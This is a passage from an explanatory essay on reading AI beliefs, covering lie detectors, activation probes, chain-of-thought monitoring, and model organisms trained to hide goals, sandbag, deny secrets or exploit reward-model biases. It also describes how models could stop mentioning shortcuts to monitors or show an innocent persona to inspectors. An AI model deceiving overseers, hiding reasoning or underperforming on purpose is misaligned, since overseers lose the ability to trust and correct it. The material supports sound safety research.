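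Researchers test whether a system uses information in its activations by editing them. In the hospital system, they could find the direction that seems to stand for "this dose is harmful" and push the activations along it for a dose the system considers safe. If the system relies on this direction, it should choose another dose, warn the nurse and answer "yes" when asked whether the dose is harmful. Pushing the other way should make it accept a dose it would have refused. If only its answer to the question changes, the direction may represent only what the system will say about harm. The researchers also need to push equally hard in random directions for comparison, since any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

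Ying and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an eight-billion-parameter model with 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

when they added a truth direction to the model's computation. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, which means that the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The edits mostly changed how confident the model was, and had little effect where it had favoured the wrong answer to begin with.

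These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge. The general direction also mixes in information about sycophancy. A failed edit also doesn't prove that the model ignores a direction. Ying and colleagues found several truth directions at right angles to one another, each of which predicted truth across many domains. After they erased the directions for one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind. With that much duplication, a model could still use one copy of a belief after an edit removed another.

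Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model does. In that case the general direction could still be useful for monitoring, because it predicts truth in many domains. But an inspector who needs to know what the system believed when it approved a dose would have to find the narrower direction it used for that decision.

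## Asking the model, and testing belief readers where the belief is known

The simplest belief reader is a question to the model. For example, we could ask the hospital system whether it believed a dose was harmful. The evaluation simulator is the best-known reason to distrust the answer, but a model may also give wrong answers about itself even when it has nothing to hide.

### Direct questions

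Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training. The ordinary version gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. They then questioned a version that other researchers had trained to pursue a real hidden objective, exploiting the biases of the systems that score a model's answers during training. This version answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective", no when asked if it had a "secret objective", and yes, falsely, when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world. It usually answered falsely when the truthful answer would have revealed its training.

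Some models make far fewer false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked 40 questions about each of four bad habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into the models. Llama confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two newer Qwen models confessed in at most 2.5%. Llama's false confessions are probably neither lies nor reports of beliefs. They also affect research on lie detection, because researchers have built many of their test models on Llama 3.3 70B.

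### Follow-up questions after a suspected lie

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed checking whether a model has lied by asking it 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, they recorded how much more likely the model was to say "yes" than "no", and they trained a classifier on the 50 resulting numbers. This works if lying shifts a model's later answers even on unrelated subjects. On lies told in pursuit of a goal, the classifier scored a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer 76% of the time.

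Cooney and colleagues also tried asking a follow-up question, "Did you lie in the last message?" Their *Did-You-Lie probe* uses the model's activations at the point where it answers yes or no, and disregards the answer itself. They trained it on conversations in which a model had been honest, had lied and then confessed, or had lied and then denied it. Asking instead whether the answer was "honest" or "truthful" worked slightly less well.

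### Training models to admit faults

Developers could also train a model to confess. Cooney and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for admitting a lie when asked about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. This persona runs on the same network, so it can use the model's activations directly, whereas an activation oracle has to interpret them from outside.

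Both ideas depend on the training examples. If developers rewarded a model only for confessing, it would learn to confess to everything, so they also have to reward honest denials, which requires knowing which denials are honest. A model that confesses whenever it has lied would score perfectly, but so would one that confesses whenever the developers could tell that it had lied. This is the same problem as the translator and the simulator, with confessions in place of reports about the diamond. Early signs that admitting small mistakes carries over to admitting other wrongdoing are encouraging, but researchers can check this only where they already know about the wrongdoing.

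### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An inspector can read it, though more often another language model does so as a monitor. If the hospital system writes "this dose is dangerous, but the doctor seems to want it" and then approves the dose, an inspector doesn't need a probe to tell that the system considered the dose dangerous. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. It describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

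But training can change a model's written reasoning without changing what the model does. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model could stop taking shortcuts, or it could keep taking them and stop mentioning them. A monitor that counted only mentions would show the same improvement in both cases.

Developers sometimes put pressure on written reasoning by accident, though this doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several of its models, and its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to make reasoning less informative. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not avoid the problem entirely. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*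 (2026) lists several other possible causes, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Rewarding certain answers might therefore change the reasoning too.

Models are also becoming more capable without a written chain of thought, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues note in *Telling FIBS* (2026). If this continues, later models will be able to do more of their reasoning where an inspector can't read it, even if nobody has trained them to conceal anything. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

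Written reasoning is much better evidence that a system had a belief than that it lacked one. If the system writes "This dose is dangerous", that is a good reason to think it believed the dose was dangerous. If its reasoning never mentions danger, the system may have had no such belief, or it may have formed one without writing it down.

### Three ways to establish a belief

Researchers can score a belief reader only on cases where they already know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence of a model's beliefs into three kinds, and they don't think any one kind is enough.

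| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | the model states the belief when it has no reason to hide it, or acts on it | different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour |
| Internals | an activation oracle reports the belief | the oracle is itself a belief reader that needs testing |
| How the belief was instilled | developers put the fact in the prompt or trained the model on it | the model may not have accepted it |

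To get behavioural evidence of a belief, researchers usually question the model when it has no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's *default belief* as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says then, which they check by sampling five answers. This method is sensible for questions about geography, but it assumes that researchers know when a model has an incentive to lie. Cooney and colleagues add that the check mustn't create the belief, as a question that contains part of the answer might. They also want evidence that the model holds the belief when it lies, since it might believe something in one conversation and not in another.

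Evidence from how a belief was instilled is easier to collect in bulk. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool. If the tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed, they label the model's statement a *knowing falsehood*. Because the label depends only on the conversation, they could assemble 163,016 labelled examples without investigating each model's beliefs. As with the bridge in the route-planning example, a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true, because the tool may have been wrong.

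Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can include a lie in their tests only if one of their methods can already expose it, at least in some setting. A belief that no method can detect is left out of the test set, so the scores may be too high.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

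One way to know what a model has learned is to train it to be wrong in a predictable way. A model trained to have a known belief, secret or flaw is called a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". For example, when the prompt names Bob, a model trained on addition problems accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

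Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an inspector who can check only easy cases and has to read a model that answers hard ones wrongly. They measured

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where each term is the chance of ranking a correct statement above an incorrect one. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on Alice's right ones. The best method scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

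The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's upcoming answer instead of the correct one. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, trained only on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions. It ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's 95% of the time, though its training data included no examples of wrong answers.

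With addition, the truth may appear in the model's activations because the model has to work out the true sum in order to get the first digit wrong. In another set, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another only by looking for words like "not" and "never", which doesn't require the right answer. The probes recovered most of the gap there too. The results are good evidence that a model can keep representing the truth while it says something else. They are weaker evidence about deception, because these models had no reason to hide anything and the name in the prompt told them which answer to give.

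### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, wrote a version of the diamond-in-the-vault example in computer code. They generated thousands of short programs in which a vault starts with a diamond in it, a protector and a robber each take some actions, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one tampered program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is equally hard, and other lines of code have set the shine and description measurements in advance.

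A language model first learns to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. The task is then to turn it into a detector that separates cases where the diamond is really there from cases where all three measurements are wrong. The detector can learn from 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 that may have been tampered with, but no labels show which ones were. Christiano and colleagues imagined the vault's developers in this position.

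Four methods clearly beat the simple ones on the diamond programs, although the article gives two conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues also wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and may fake its accounts instead. On these stories, the best method was still far from perfect, and some simple methods tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real successes. The simple methods beat the special ones at telling whether a piece of code was correct.

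These scores measure whether a detector finds the truth, which differs from the model's belief if the model never noticed the tampering. In the code-checking task, even a detector trained on the true answers did badly, so the model may not have had the information that the other methods were meant to extract.

### Models that keep secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that conceal something they know. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal the instruction. A third answers as if the user were of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

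Cywiński and colleagues checked whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required knowing them. The gender model, for example, had to answer questions whose right answer depended on whether a man or a woman was asking. The trained models did far better than the original ones, and about as well as a model that had the secret written in its prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most successful techniques used only the text of the conversation and got around the audited model's learned habits of secrecy. With them, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but they were much less effective for the secret word. Techniques that examined the model's internals also helped with the instruction and the gender, though less.

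Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods did worse when the auditor asked for the secret directly because a model can refuse to answer without first calling up the secret, so the activations at that moment may not contain it. In Chalmers's terms, the belief is dispositional but not occurrent. An inspector who read the activations during a refusal could conclude that the model didn't know the user's gender, even though the model might use that knowledge a minute later to give medical advice.

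They also found a flaw in their first draft, where they had trained the secret-word and gender models only on material about the secret. This biased the activations toward the secret in general, so internal methods looked unrealistically effective for the secret word. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

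Planting a false belief in a model can separate what the model believes from what is true, which ordinary test questions don't do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their most successful method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. For comparison, they tried stating the fact persuasively in the prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

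They measured the *depth* of a belief in three ways. A deep belief should affect related tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should hold up when challenged, including in a debate with another model that argues against it. And the model should represent it internally the way it represents things it learned in the ordinary way.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting changed how the models did related tasks, but they often gave up the belief when someone argued with them. The models trained on documents mostly kept the belief, and some tried to persuade their opponents. They also kept it when Slocum and colleagues told them they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later trained models specifically to accept facts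 from the prompt. These beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they gave way under repeated objections more than beliefs from documents did.

Plausibility made a large difference. A document-trained model could solve physics problems using a false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated this law, the same model identified the law as the error. It isn't clear whether the model believes the law, and a probe's answer can't be right or wrong until someone decides whether it does.

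Slocum and colleagues' probe results are among the best evidence that probes can follow a model's beliefs instead of the truth. They trained ordinary probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes mostly labelled the false version true and the true version false, as a correct belief reader should. But the probes did the same for false claims that came only from the prompt, which the models often abandoned under pressure. So the probes may have been detecting what the models were currently ready to say, which is shallower than belief.

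A stricter test used simple probes to look for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The probes found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones from the documents. These included every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For instance, a model trained to do badly on a test may have learned a reflex that links certain questions to wrong answers. If it denies underperforming and does not believe that it is, the denial is honest, and a lie detector is right not to flag it. Published results for lie detectors, good or bad, are hard to interpret if the labels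 marking which statements are lies may be wrong.

They therefore ran two tests. The easier one used *prompted* lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. This produced about 5,000 examples in total. Half the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They tested 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, with four detectors: the method with 50 unrelated questions, the Did-You-Lie probe, an ordinary probe trained on factual statements, and a judge model that read the written reasoning.

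All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. This is encouraging because it suggests that capable models represent their lies in ways that are easier to read. However, the result applies only to lies that a prompt asked for, and some of those prompts may have led a model to play a character who sincerely believes the false answer.

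The harder test used 13 new model organisms of seven types, built on two related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each type, the researchers wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers under that prompt, had a stronger model tidy them up, and trained the organism on the answers without the prompt. One organism believes that its user is female. When the user asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "allée", the feminine form. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does and that it should deny this, then answers that it has no information.

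The researchers kept only conversations in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether the beliefs carried over to new situations. One Qwen version of the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of new cases, and the other did so in 78%. By contrast, the version of Cywiński and colleagues' model meant to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

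In the table below, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the chance of ranking a lie above an honest answer.

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
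| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the test included only lies that were visible in the reasoning. The last column shows that the probes retained some information. They did poorly partly because the researchers had set the threshold for raising an alarm using ordinary conversations. The researchers also gave the gender secret in a prompt to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 there, so its failure on the fine-tuned model probably came from the fine-tuning, not from the type of lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still help as one tool among several.

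Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results a few months later on seven of these organism types and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on their big collection of knowing falsehoods. On five of the eight organisms, the probes ranked false denials of a hidden goal above honest denials at least 90% of the time. On the two gender models, the figures were 81% and 83%. They did about as well with a much simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Asking can therefore work even when the model's actual reply is another denial.

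The exception was the model that deliberately does badly at maths, on which the probe scored only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. Activation oracles gave this some support, and the probe's score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the test was supposed to include only denials that a monitor had flagged as lies after reading the model's reasoning, which is some evidence that the model did have the belief. When a belief reader and a label disagree like this, researchers have no independent way to tell which is wrong.

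Their own organism recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to paying customers and conceals this goal, but behaves normally with non-paying users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the organism's false denials of the goal to paying customers, but only 2% of the same denials to non-paying users. The researchers suggest that the persona non-paying users meet "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, an inspector could question the model at length through a free account, use a good belief reader, and learn nothing about how it treats paying customers.

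### Planted beliefs and beliefs from ordinary training

A model organism's belief may differ from one that forms during ordinary training, and the differences can make a belief reader look better or worse than it is. Narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in the activations, as in Cywiński and colleagues' first draft, and these traces make a planted belief too easy to find. If the training produced only a reflex, there is no belief to find, and a good reader will seem to fail. Cywiński and colleagues note that their secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning. A secret that developed over several stages of training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

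Planted beliefs can also carry traces of how they were planted. Slocum and colleagues found that their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Their stricter probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked and partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios. Cooney and colleagues' organisms learned from a prompted model's answers, so they may still resemble prompted models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. A model that hid a belief because training had rewarded hiding it might be much harder to read.

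Supporters of this research can reply that varied test models narrow the gap. A reader that works only on secrets from one kind of fine-tuning may have learned to detect traces of that fine-tuning rather than the beliefs. This is less likely if the reader also works on beliefs from prompts, documents and other training methods, in several unrelated models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results support this reply, since their probes were trained mainly on statements that contradicted something earlier in a conversation and still detected most of the hidden goals. Slocum and colleagues' results also support it, since their most plausible implanted facts looked like genuine knowledge. Cooney and colleagues propose going further, with contests in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch those models.

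This reply is partly convincing, and the tests have clearly improved since 2023. But a test set can only include beliefs that some known method can confirm, however varied it becomes. The cases that worry safety researchers most will therefore be the last to enter one. Researchers also wrote down each of these beliefs before planting it, as in "the user is female" or "bakers bake cakes at 450°F". To pass such tests, a reader only has to recognise beliefs that someone has already thought of and put into a sentence.

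## Matching the system's concepts to the words of the rule

Suppose researchers had a perfect record of the hospital system's internal states and how they affect one another. The record might show that internal quantity number 4,071 rose sharply just before the system approved a dose. It wouldn't show whether the system believed the dose was harmful, because "harmful" is a word in the rule and nothing in the record has that label. The researchers would still have to work out which of the system's states, if any, correspond to that word.

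An *ontology* is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a system's internal concepts don't correspond to the ones people use to state questions and rules. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right correspondence *ontology identification*.

### A diamond made of particles

The predictor in the vault example might represent the room only as particles, each with a type, a position and a velocity. It would have no variable for "diamond", but the reporter would still have to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

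One way to translate the rule is to check whether the space above the pedestal contains enough carbon atoms, bonded in the arrangement that makes a diamond. This check detects a swap for a glass copy, but not for a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size. A better translation would follow the atoms of the original stone and check whether most of them are still on the pedestal. But if a thief chips off a third of the stone, somebody has to decide whether the rest is still "the diamond".

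Only the interpretation of the owner's words varies here, since the positions of the particles are known. A predictor that also models people could help by predicting how the owner would use the word in many hypothetical cases, but an evaluation simulator needs the same ability.

Christiano and colleagues find this kind of physical mismatch useful to think about but unlikely. They also imagine a system that makes long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, where people might not recognise the system's internal structures as concepts. They thought large language models already contained a lot of computation that nobody could recognise.

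### Three ways concepts can line up

| Relation | Example | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | one variable is high exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal | to find that variable |
| Computable | the system represents particles, and their positions determine whether the diamond is there | to find the right calculation, which may be very long |
| No determinate counterpart | several calculations fit everything people mean by the word but disagree about this case | a decision about what the word should mean |

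*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example in which a concept lacks a definite counterpart even in a tiny world. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent has a goal defined in one ontology and then adopts a better one, in which the goal may have no clear meaning. In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

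De Blanc looked for translations in both directions between the five-square model and the old four-square model. A good pair of translations lets the agent predict the results of its moves in one model by translating into the other, making the prediction there and translating the result back. The best pair his program found matched the end squares of the two models, and matched the second and fourth squares of the five-square model with the inner squares of the old one. It matched the middle square with both inner squares, giving them probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

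The agent's goal still applies because the right end has a clear counterpart. But if a rule forbade the agent to enter the second of the four squares, and the agent stood in the middle of the five, no further information about the corridor could settle whether it had broken the rule. So whether a mismatch matters depends on the rule. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. It also requires both ontologies to be written out in full, which nobody can do for the concepts people use.

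### Finding a concept without knowing what it is made of

Christiano and colleagues came to this problem through a proposal for better training data. People would adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, and use it to label cases they couldn't otherwise judge. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could use it to label only the camera footage. They compared this to aliens giving humanity the code of the simulation we live in. With enough study, people might find the parts that correspond to everyday life, and the match might then seem obvious. Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure that would recognise the right match in any model, but didn't have one. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

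They also narrowed the problem by counting a reporter as failing only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This leaves out borderline cases, including most of those where a concept has no definite counterpart. That is sensible for a research programme, but a rule containing the word "never" has to apply to borderline cases too.

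Christiano (2022), in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, tried to locate a concept without first understanding the system's ontology. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch between "alive" and "dead" by simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally. In his example, scientists can't see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B, each of which fires when its own cell is alive. B fires 100 steps after A about a hundred times more often than chance would predict. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know what it is made of.

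They train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, then search inside it for the reason the two signals go together. The explanation would be roughly that five particular cells sometimes come alive and nothing blocks them. To decide whether a glider caused a new pair of signals, a program checks whether those events happened in the model this time, so nobody has to understand the cells. Christiano hopes a similar method could distinguish real footage of safe people from fake footage.

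The method has serious gaps. The program might flag a glider as an anomaly because it formed in an unusual way. The program can also make any new case look anomalous, because every new case has some feature that was rare in training. It can use an explanation that applies only when that feature is absent, which would cover nearly all the training cases but not the new one.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a simpler version of the problem, in which each human concept is a weighted sum of the system's features. People's judgements of cases they understand then remove the ambiguity, provided those cases are varied enough. This condition is doubtful for the vault, because if a certain kind of tampering never occurs in any case that people understand, their judgements can't determine how much weight it should have.

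Friedl and colleagues assume a shared set of variables, so their impossibility result doesn't depend on ontology mismatch. They leave open what would count as an honest answer when the question is about something with no counterpart in the system's model.

### When a translation must exist

A more hopeful view is that capable learners end up with many of the same concepts because they are learning about the same world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) think this already happens to a large extent. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Researchers have also found that neural networks contain many concepts people can recognise.

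Wentworth and Lorell prove when a translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them using different hidden variables, called *latents*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the latent, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** she could work out the latent from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

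The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. Measuring either of two separate regions reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can compute it from any latent of his own that also satisfies mediation. Such a latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since it can be determined from either part.

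Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. He could then compute Alice's latent only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. The average uncertainty that remains about that side is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

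For concepts that meet the conditions, the theorem guarantees that a correct translation exists, which rules out the worst kind of mismatch. But it doesn't provide a way to find the translation or a bound on its length, so the reporter's dictionary could still be impractically large. The system and the people also have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide the world into those parts. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. They expect many learners to use them where they do, since a natural latent is the most compact summary of what the two parts share, but this is an intuition they don't prove.

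Average error is also a poor measure for rules about rare events. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond in 2% of cases, as in the earlier vault example, a camera that can't tell the fake from the diamond leaves only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. That is close to the error in the coin example, but the camera can't detect any of the replacements, which are the cases the owner cares about.

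### Whether networks converge in practice

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. To test it, they took 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with the vision model.

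Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with far more images and captions to choose from. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. Two models may agree on a small collection only because it contains nothing more similar. In a large one, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

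Larger networks can also get higher similarity scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs. This removed most of the trend toward overall similarity, though items still had similar neighbours across models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend. They also argue that at least part of the fall Koepke and colleagues found occurred because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a bigger collection, which makes the test stricter. They consider it an open question whether networks converge overall.

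*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming", while accepting that there is no consensus on what they converge to. But some of the similarity between networks does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. The untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, so a shared architecture probably explains a good part of the resemblance.

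The evidence most relevant to a belief reader concerns individual concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models from different developers. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and descriptions of its features carried over between models. An inspector who had labelled one model's features could therefore reuse some of that work on the next. However, the training pushed the models to share features. Separately trained dictionaries differ in most of their features, even when only the random starting point changes.

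Besides agreeing with each other, the networks' concepts have to match people's, and the inspector has to know which concept matches the word in the rule. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) offers some evidence that brains and language models represent meaning in similar ways across languages. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. Two networks could group the same doses together, but that group could represent "unusual doses" rather than "harmful doses".

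### Harm, consent and control

Even if networks converge on concepts like "diamond" and "car", they may not converge on harm, consent or control, which safety rules tend to use. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions suggest one reason. A diamond affects the light in the room, the weight on the pedestal and much else, so many separate parts of the world reveal where it is. But whether a patient consented may depend on whether they understood one sentence in one conversation. People also disagree about these concepts. Chemotherapy damages healthy tissue but may save the patient's life, so even a system with exactly the same concepts as humans could be unsure whether to call it harmful.

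*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that how closely models' representations of word meanings resemble people's depends heavily on how concrete the words are. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties or situations they associated with abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into categories such as emotions, social situations and word associations. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at 0.38, while the patterns of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so similarity among models doesn't guarantee that their concepts match human ones.

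Two points make this result less bleak. When the models directly rated words on qualities such as emotion, the best correlation was only about 0.1 below the human level. A model may also be able to tell which acts are unjust while having different associations with the word "justice". But the experiment does show that a model's unprompted associations can differ from those it gives when asked, and a safety rule also has to apply when nobody is asking the model about the rule's concepts.

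The most direct evidence about harm comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). The researchers gave 14 models pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The researchers copied the activity of individual model components from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved. The components that mattered most for moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the effect on the other verdicts as on the moral ones when the prompt contained the word "morally", and nearly the same share when it didn't.

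An inspector who searched for "harmful" by looking for whatever changes the system's verdicts might find only a general sense of badness. A tool built on that finding could report a belief about harm when the system had only represented an email as rude. The models did contain more specific information. When the prompt asked what kind of matter a phrase described, they favoured the human annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models where Liga and colleagues tested this, removing or swapping it weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2% to 11%. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and larger models might rely on this information more.

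Other researchers find more structure. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that one family of models represents moral concerns such as care and sanctity in distinct directions that share a component. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and describes models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment", because they separate in the same way as the categories in human-labelled text. These findings make it more likely that a model has something close to the concept of harm, but they don't show that the model and the people who wrote the rule would agree about a new case, such as an experimental drug with unfamiliar side effects.

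### Building rules from simpler concepts

Developers could avoid the word "harmful" by forbidding the hospital system from approving a dose if it believes that the patient's heart will stop within a day. A stopped heart is much easier to identify than harm, and people can check many examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define acceptable goals for a very general and powerful system.

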